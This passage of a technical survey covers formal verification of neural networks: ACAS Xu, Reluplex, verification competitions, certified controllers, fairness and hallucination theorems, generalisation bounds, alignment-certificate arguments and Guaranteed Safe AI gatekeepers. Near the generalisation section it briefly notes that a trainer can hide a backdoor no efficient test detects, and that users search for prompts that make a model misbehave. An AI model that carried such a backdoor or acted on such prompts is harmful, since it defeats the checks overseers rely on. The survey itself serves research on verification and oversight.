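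Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas like this for different advisories, speeds and pilot delays, and proved them correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof covers any sequence of advisories that satisfies the formulas, so it does not depend on a particular version of the table. They then compared the formulas with the table's advisory at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points.

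With a three-second pilot delay, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no available advisory was at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a provably safe advisory existed but the table gave a different one. A second comparison, which assumed an immediate pilot response, gave similar figures. In one of its counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. If neither changed course, they would pass each other in about 22 seconds, about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table advises "do not climb", so the aircraft levels off, and the intruder passes about 67 feet below it. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began improving those estimates.

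Many of the 15 billion points are probably not dangerous, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct itself a few seconds later. Passing the comparison does not guarantee safety either, because the model excludes turns and sensor errors, and the comparison covers only grid points. The system interpolates between these points, and the advisory it chooses in the middle of a cell may not be the best one at any corner. Even so, the analysis found specific faults in a table that its designers had optimised and tested at length.

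### From the table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table needed more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. They settled on 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and uses a distance, two angles and two speeds to score five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

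The published standard for ACAS Xu specifies lookup tables, not neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) called the ACAS Xu networks an early prototype. The networks became famous as a test case for verification methods.

Compressing the table into neural networks made the system harder to check. An engineer who found a wrong entry in the table could see which situation it concerned, but no weight in a network corresponds to a single situation, and changing one weight can alter the advice in many. The networks also only approximate the table, so the dynamic programming that produced it guarantees nothing about them. Earlier certification work had tested the logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that such tests cannot rule out faults at the infinitely many inputs between those tested.

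### Splitting a network into linear cases

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if positive, or zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which case applies to each unit, the network is a linear function. The simplex algorithm can then quickly find an input that violates a given property, or show that none exists for that choice.

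For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs their sum. We can prove that the output never exceeds 1.2 when x is between −1 and 1 by checking two cases. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Solving these two linear problems proves the property for every input in the range.

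Checking an ACAS Xu network this way could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them. It modifies simplex so that a unit's output can temporarily be inconsistent with its input, and repairs these inconsistencies as it searches. It splits a unit into two cases only after several repairs have failed. It also tracks the range of values each unit can take, because a unit whose total is always positive in the region under study doesn't need to be split. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the units often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

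Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
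| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

For one of the two refuted properties, the researchers decided that the specification was wrong and the 35 networks were behaving acceptably, because the system has a strong bias towards repeating its previous advisory. The other, the last property, exposed a real disagreement between a network and the table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Proving the first property took the most computation, about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks.

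### Why checking a network is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. The proof converts any 3SAT problem into a network. A 3SAT condition requires at least one of three values a, b and c to be true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a single ReLU can test this:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).

The result is 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. Where a condition negates a value, the network subtracts that value from 1, which swaps true and false. Extra units keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, and the verifier must determine whether any input makes the total equal n. Such an input exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3SAT problem, which would prove that P equals NP.

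The theorem concerns the worst case, and many particular networks are easier to verify. It also explains why anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, while nobody knows how to give similarly short evidence that none exists. A proof may take millions of cases to record. Reluplex did not produce such a record, so its positive results came without a proof that an independent program could check.

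Verification tools have improved since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu networks were still among the benchmarks, alongside image classifiers and a vision transformer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower limits on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property being checked holds, it divides the problem and computes new limits for each part. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

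The scoring gave tools 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually did not know the right answer. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if its counterexample worked. A tool that reported a proof did not have to supply comparable evidence.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, rounding can reverse their order, and the network on the aircraft may give advice that the proof ruled out. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

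The competition had run into the same difficulty. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated a property only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers ran it on one fixed version of the software. If the outputs met their conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the result did not count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues say that these rules make results reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for every computer. If the maximum rounding error is known, an engineer can allow for it by proving a slightly stronger property.

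### The network in the loop

Each of the ten Reluplex properties concerns a single piece of advice, so none of them rules out a collision. An aircraft's path depends on a long series of advice, and each piece changes what the network receives next. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, lists this cumulative effect among the main obstacles to proving such networks safe.

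Some tools analyze the aircraft and the network together. They start with a set of possible positions and speeds, work out every advisory the network could give, and compute a new set that contains every state the aircraft could reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four such tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, has nine small networks that advise climbs and descents every second. The benchmark specifications typically cover a limited time. For example, one requires that a car not get too close to the one in front within five seconds.

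*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on a theorem by Jeannin and colleagues. The theorem shows that if all of a network's advice satisfies their safety formulas, no collision follows, however long the encounter lasts. A tool therefore has to check only single decisions. The method took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network for vertical avoidance or list all its counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network first advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate.

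### Building the guarantee into the controller

A designer can also correct a network's decisions instead of verifying them. Jeannin and colleagues suggested that ACAS X could check each advisory in flight and replace it if it was outside the safe region. Donti, Roderick and colleagues built a similar correction into the network in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (2020). They start with a function V that measures how far the system is from its target. For each state, they compute the set of actions that make V shrink at a required rate, even under the worst disturbance the model allows. If the network proposes an action outside the set, a final layer replaces it with the nearest action inside.

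In a simple example, a system's deviation x changes at a rate of x + u + d, where u is the control action and d is an unknown disturbance of up to half the size of x. The action must make V = x² shrink at a rate of at least V. When x is 1, V changes at a rate of 2(1 + u + 0.5) in the worst case. This must be −1 or less, so u must be −2 or less. The network's final layer therefore leaves a proposed action of −3 unchanged but changes −1 to −2.

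The guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, because it comes entirely from the final layer. Donti and colleagues proved that a suitable action always exists for several standard classes of system. In their simulations, ordinary reinforcement learning often produced unstable controllers when there were disturbances. The corrected networks stayed stable and performed better than traditional robust controllers. However, the proof requires known limits on the disturbances and does not limit the action's strength. A motor with a maximum strength of 1 could not carry out the corrected command in the example.

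Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, correct the network's weights during training instead. If they cannot certify a required stability margin after a training step, they move the weights to nearby values for which they can. They assume nothing about each hidden unit except that its output lies between zero and its input, which makes the calculation manageable but can lead them to reject networks that are in fact stable.

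### Searching for controllers that come with proofs

In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) used language models to design spacecraft controllers, but the finished controllers contain no language model. The models propose numbers for both a simple control law and a certificate that the law works. On two of the three problems, a program checks each certificate in exact arithmetic during the search. On the third, the exact checks come after the search. The language model does not have to be trustworthy, because the search can return only a certified design. The best designs also receive proofs in Lean.

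In the docking problem, a spacecraft must reach its target without breaking a speed limit. The score is the number of steps within which the certificate guarantees docking, and the table gives the median over 20 runs.

| Search method | Guaranteed docking time (steps) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 |
| Classical method that also optimises the certificate | 40 |
| Standard classical method | 52 |
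| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 |

The two best models beat the standard method in every run, but most of their advantage disappeared when the classical method also chose certificates to suit the objective. In a third problem, controlling a spacecraft's orientation, a hand-tuned controller had a larger guaranteed region than the typical result of any search.

The remaining problem was to pursue a target that can manoeuvre. The proofs cover every strategy within the target's thrust limit, while a simulation can try only some of them. The proofs still depend on the model of motion. When Jain and colleagues changed how the model divides time into steps, the ranking of the best pursuit controllers changed.

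They also tested whether it is enough to look for certificates after the search, much as Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks only after training. A random search that ranked docking controllers only by simulated performance produced 10,120 new designs, and none passed the certificate check. When the search reserved half its places for certified designs, 515 of 10,120 passed. They then looked for new certificates for the 9,399 designs from the first search that had passed a basic stability screen, and found them for two. The others may still be safe, since a different kind of certificate might exist.

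## Theorems that bind learned predictors and language models

Tools like Reluplex prove properties of one network at a time and are still far from handling a large language model. Some theorems instead apply to every learned system that makes a certain kind of prediction, regardless of how it works inside, just as Bode's integral applies to every linear feedback loop of a certain kind.

Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, gives reasons to want such theorems. He expects language models to remain black boxes, partly because billions of parameters interact and partly because many architectures and training methods work well, so there is no single correct design to derive from first principles. Statistical methods can relate a model's inputs to its outputs without explaining the mechanism. Su expects these methods to form a "mosaic" of separate topics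 rather than a unified theory like Shannon's, and the theorems so far are a mixed collection.

### Equal precision and equal error rates

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

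Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that the second made the first unavoidable. Four quantities describe how a tool performs on a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The precision is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
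- The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

Any three of them determine the fourth:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

The identity follows from counting people. For example, a tool might have a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
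| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 150 of 500 | 90 of 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A designer can equalise the false-positive rates only by letting the precision or the miss rate differ between the groups. Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 13% at the same precision means missing 70% of its reoffenders. Setting both error rates to 30% in both groups lowers group B's precision to 50%. In the Florida records that ProPublica used, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the precision and miss rate in the table, these base rates would produce false-positive rates of about 31% and 19%.

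Many tools give each person a probability instead of a label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three requirements for such scores. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders, x, must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of non-reoffenders, y.

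Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. That average is also px + (1 − p)y, so

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the scores predict every case perfectly. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that if scores nearly meet all three requirements, then either the scores are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

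These trade-off laws apply to any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition. They apply to Rudin's three-rule list as much as to COMPAS, so making a model readable does not avoid the conflict. Better information reduces it, because both groups' false-positive rates fall towards zero as precision approaches 1.

The laws imply that an unequal false-positive rate does not prove that a designer was careless, and that a vendor who promises equal precision and equal error rates for groups with different base rates must be wrong unless the tool is perfect. But a tool that labels people by tossing a coin also satisfies the identity, so satisfying it is no evidence that a tool is good. The identity also does not settle which requirement matters most. Chouldechova concentrated on false positives because she was considering policies under which a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. Some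 agencies use similar scores to decide who should receive extra support, and then a false positive may benefit the person labelled. The calculation also treats recorded reoffending as the truth, so the base rates are misleading if the police arrest one group more readily than another.

### Why language models invent facts

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often some models do this. They made conditions easy for the model by assuming that its training data contain no errors. The theorem also needs four further assumptions:

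- The facts are arbitrary, so no rule lets the model work out a fact it has not seen.
- False statements of the same kind greatly outnumber true ones.
- On average, every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true.
- The model is calibrated. Roughly, if a set of statements to which it gives similar probabilities makes up 5% of its output, that set also makes up 5% of real text.

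The limit depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. If the statements came in random order, the last one had a 20% chance of being among those 200, and so of being about somebody new. The next statement therefore also has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

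A calibrated model must give birthdays absent from its training data in about 20% of its birthday statements, because real text does. It has no way to determine which dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

The original bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays this term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. It works only for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a stronger version that also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". With 99% probability,

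error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state an answer appearing only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures miscalibration. With a billion birthday examples, s = 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least about 19%. With a million examples, this minimum falls to about 8% because the third term is larger. For the billion-example case, Kalai and colleagues also gave an algorithm with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the 19% minimum can't be raised much.

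Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can use it as a classifier that accepts statements above a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, apart from correction terms like those above.

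The same comparison covers errors that come from a weak model rather than from missing facts. A trigram model, an older design, predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it sees only "out of" in both cases. Its error rate on this pair is at least one half. More data would not help, but a model that looks further back can complete both.

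### How abstaining avoids the limit

A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does one that only recites true training data. Both avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. In the birthday example, the reciting model outputs only statements it has seen, which make up just 80% of real text. Its δ is therefore about 20%, and the lower limit falls to zero.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to remove this kind of mismatch. If a model gives its most likely statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would improve its predictions, and almost any large network can learn such a simple correction. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond this stage. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but this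 makes it less well calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep hallucinating partly because of how developers score them. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only raise a model's score. They proposed stating a penalty in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

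Abstaining reduces hallucination in practice, but the model answers fewer questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two older models with about equal knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each gave an acceptable description of the subject for 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma rarely abstained and hallucinated on 58.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each abstained on about half of the questions.

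Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model cannot avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration if it produces anything outside its training data. The main idea is that if every unseen statement has the same small chance of being true, nearly all of the model's new statements will be false on average, whichever ones it produces. A larger training set does not change this as long as the model still produces new statements.

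That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model can reliably add two numbers it has never seen together because arithmetic follows rules, and Kalai and Vempala excluded such facts from their theorem. They also found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. Lawyers have paid a $5,000 fine for citing court cases that an AI system made up, but the theorem does not explain errors about well-documented cases. Better models or a database lookup might remove the causes of those errors.

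The theorem helps a designer decide which errors to reduce with better training and which to handle by having the model abstain or look up the answer. It puts no upper limit on how often a particular model hallucinates, so users still need measurements of that rate.

### Compression and performance on new data

The rule of three applies to systems tested on fresh trials. A learned model's success on its training examples might be memorisation, because the model was fitted to them. A generalisation bound limits how much worse the model can do on new examples from the same source.

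The simplest version extends the rule of three. Suppose someone fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data, and the trained model turns out to have a description L bits long. At most 2^L models have descriptions of that length. A model that fails on a fraction p of cases has a chance of at most e^(−pn) of getting through n random examples without a failure. The chance that any of the 2^L models does so is therefore at most 2^L e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives, for a model that made no mistakes in training,

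p ≤ (0.69L + 3)/n.

When L is 0 this is the rule of three, and each bit in the model's description adds 0.69 to the 3. If a model has a 10,000-bit description and made no mistakes on a million training examples, its failure rate on new ones is at most about 0.7%. For a model with a billion parameters stored at 32 bits each, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 22,000. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no failure rate can exceed 1.

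Most models do make mistakes in training, and for them the corresponding bound is

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((0.69L + 3)/(2n)).

For the 10,000-bit model and a million examples, the square root is about 0.06, or six percentage points.

A useful bound for a large network therefore requires a description much shorter than its list of parameters. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach to work by Zhou and others in 2019. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pre-trained language models, covering models with up to nearly a billion parameters. Training was restricted to a small number of adjustable directions, but the resulting models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted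 individual tokens (words or parts of words) as data instead of whole documents. This increased n so much that milder compression was enough to obtain bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B (70 billion parameters).

### Describing a model by how it learned

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found much shorter descriptions of a model by recording its training instead of its parameters. They use a student model and a teacher model that learns from real data.

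1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate texts, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
2. The teacher accepts one of them, by a rule that makes the accepted texts follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The encoder writes down the number of the accepted text, and the student trains on that text.

Anyone with the list of numbers can repeat the training and rebuild the student without the teacher. When the two models agree, the teacher usually accepts an early candidate, whose number takes few bits to write. The description therefore grows more slowly when the student has less left to learn.

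For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, the description takes about one bit per parameter, compared with about four in the best earlier bounds. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the largest term in the formula for language models then allows the average probability that a model gives to the correct next token to fall by a factor of about 1.5 on new text, compared with about 4.5 at four bits. A further term makes both factors larger. Larger models reached the same quality of prediction with shorter descriptions and fewer bits per parameter. If that trend continues, the guaranteed limit on the gap in prediction quality between training text and new text will shrink towards zero.

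The bound covers the student, not the teacher it imitates. Qiu and colleagues can calculate roughly how long the list of numbers would be, but nobody can produce the list for a large model, because the search for an acceptable candidate takes exponentially longer as the models disagree more. The bound is still valid because it requires only that a short description exists.

Even a perfect bound of this kind would concern how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are true. A base model that predicts new text well will still invent birthdays.

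Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the accuracy of answers instead. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using problems that a program can mark. Only the change to the model counts towards L, because the base model already existed. They first trained an adjustment of ordinary size, then taught a second copy of the base model to imitate the result using very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The penalty they report for three of the four subjects implies that the final adjustment takes up about a kilobyte.

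The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the original accuracy. With 95% confidence, their accuracy on new questions is at most 6 to 11 percentage points below what Zhu and colleagues measured. It is also at least 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so training taught the models something that carries over to new questions. The guarantee assumes that the base model had not already learned from the training questions. Some of those questions came from well-known public collections, which may well have been in its pre-training data.

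### What an average leaves out

A fresh test is a better way to find out how accurate a finished model is. The tester chooses the questions after training, so L drops out of the formula, and 10,000 new questions are enough to measure the accuracy to within 1.2 points. A generalisation bound is mainly useful for explaining why a model with billions of parameters can do well on new data at all. It also provides a guarantee when every available example was used for training.

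Neither method helps much with rare harm. A six-point margin allows 60,000 additional wrong answers per million, and the bound counts dangerous and harmless errors equally. A designer could instead count only dangerous answers as failures, but even if the model's description took only 100 bits, supporting a failure rate below one in a million would take about 72 million training examples without a dangerous answer.

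The bounds also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail when conditions change, unless someone collects and labels examples from the new conditions. The assumption also fails when a user searches for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, because such a prompt is not drawn at random from that distribution. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of its behaviour will find.

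### Must a powerful predictor be complex?

Some theorems seem to rule out any simple or provable form of advanced AI. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

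He proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, a short additional piece of code can generate the sequence whose every digit is the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. For example, if the predictor expects each digit to repeat the last one, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

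Legg then showed that when n is large, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. If there were such a proof, a short search program could go through all possible proofs until it found one, then output the predictor. The search program would be a short description of that predictor, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg estimated that such proofs become impossible once n is around 1,000 bits. He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

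The theorems are correct, but they concern a stronger ability than anyone needs. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are too slow to compute for anyone to meet them in practice. That short predictor is far too slow to use, so the result does not supply a simple and practical design, but it does show that Legg's theorem cannot rule one out. Legg also measured the complexity of the learning program, not of what it has learned. A training program can contain far more than 1,000 bits and still be a few thousand lines that people can read.

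Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this kind in *Impossibility Results in AI* and sorted them by how they work into five types: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. They found that some of the theorems were too specific to apply widely or rested on unstated assumptions.

### Does a theorem rule out certified alignment?

Unstated assumptions also matter in Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*. An AI system is aligned, in this argument, if it meets a mathematically defined standard of behaviour on every possible input. Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

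- It never approves a misaligned system.
- It approves every aligned system.
- It always finishes in a reasonable time.

The argument relies partly on the NP-completeness of network verification. For systems that can run any program, it uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can answer a nontrivial question about what programs compute for every program. Agarwal notes that the NP-completeness result, rather than Rice's theorem, applies to today's language models because their memory and precision are limited.

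Both results concern procedures that must give the right answer for every system, which an engineer does not need. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but people can still write a sorting program and prove that it works for lists of any length. A checker that accepts only programs with valid proofs will reject many correct programs, but this does not affect a designer who can supply a proof. Agarwal agrees that a procedure can have any two of the three properties. The paper's example of a fast verifier that makes no false approvals covers only a limited range of inputs. But a proof about a system built to be provable can cover all inputs, as it does for the final layer that Donti and colleagues added to their controllers.

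The other part of Agarwal's argument is statistical. A fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those but differ on others. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a test with no inputs in that range cannot distinguish them.

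But a verifier can read the threshold. A tester who sees only outputs could try the input 0.05, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. The proof implicitly assumes that a verifier learns about a system only by running it. If P equalled NP, a fast program could reason about the weights to answer every question of the kind that Reluplex handles, for infinitely many inputs at once, yet Agarwal claims that the barrier would remain even then. The statistical argument is the same as Flint's argument about the limits of testing.

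Agarwal also tested a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A fast method that tracks the range of possible values through each layer proved this for regions covering up to 49% of the square, but gave no answer for regions covering 64% or more. Exact verifiers can handle networks that small, so the result shows a weakness of this method rather than a general limit. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have had the property.

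Agarwal advises anyone who makes a safety claim to state which inputs and which specification it covers, how likely it is to be wrong, and what falls outside it. This advice does not depend on the theorem.

The argument also assumes a mathematical definition of alignment, which nobody has written for a general-purpose language model. A system built to be provable does not need a verifier that works on every system, but its designer still has to state what to prove.

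## Proposals to guarantee advanced AI without understanding its internals

Researchers have proposed several ways to guarantee advanced AI without explaining its internal workings. Guaranteed Safe AI would prove that a system's actions are acceptable in a mathematical model of the world. A Bayesian proposal would bound the probability of harm by using many such models at once. The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate from a network's weights how often it will fail. So far, none of these methods works on a general-purpose language model.

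### A certificate relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed that a powerful AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is correct.

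A made-up example shows what such a certificate can look like. Suppose a controller has to keep a reactor's temperature below a danger limit. In the world model, the temperature rises or falls by one degree every minute, and the controller always makes a fall at least twice as likely as a rise. The specification requires that, starting from 10 degrees below the limit, the chance of ever reaching it is under 0.1%.

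The certificate is a formula that gives each temperature a score of 1/2^d, where d is the number of degrees below the limit. At the limit itself, the score is 1. If a rise has a probability of 1/3, the average score one minute later is

1/3 × 1/2^(d−1) + 2/3 × 1/2^(d+1) = 1/2^d,

which is the same as before. Less likely rises make the average smaller. Since the average never grows, the chance of ever reaching a score of 1 cannot exceed the starting score, which is 1/2¹⁰, or 0.098%.

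A supermartingale is a score whose average never grows. Anyone can check the arithmetic without knowing how the controller chooses its actions. The controller could be a neural network, if someone has proved that it makes the score twice as likely to fall as to rise.

Nobody has to trust whoever found the certificate, either, so in the full plan a powerful AI system would design both the controller and its certificate. A simple "gatekeeper" would release the controller only if the certificate passed its check. The spacecraft controllers of Jain and colleagues are a small working example.

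### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been trying to put this plan into practice since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ends in late 2027. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that AI could safely run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

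In November 2025, ARIA called off its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs.

It then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would instead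 work on making society more resilient.

ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some theory projects as closed and others as still active, including one on supermartingale certificates led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. It also shows that funding is still open for cybersecurity projects.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A good precedent is an American military research programme that put verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, on real vehicles such as a helicopter. The verified components withstood sustained attempts to break in. But a proof about a firewall covers ordinary software, which an AI system may have written, and does not show what that AI system will do next.

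### Consulting every plausible theory

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a world model that is accurate enough. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed considering many theories of the world at once. A Bayesian predictor gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. Before an AI agent acts, the predictor checks whether the action would be dangerous under any theory that is still plausible.

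Suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

Averaging over the theories gives about a 0.7% chance of harm. That would be far too low if C were true, so a cautious predictor uses the highest estimate from any theory it cannot yet rule out.

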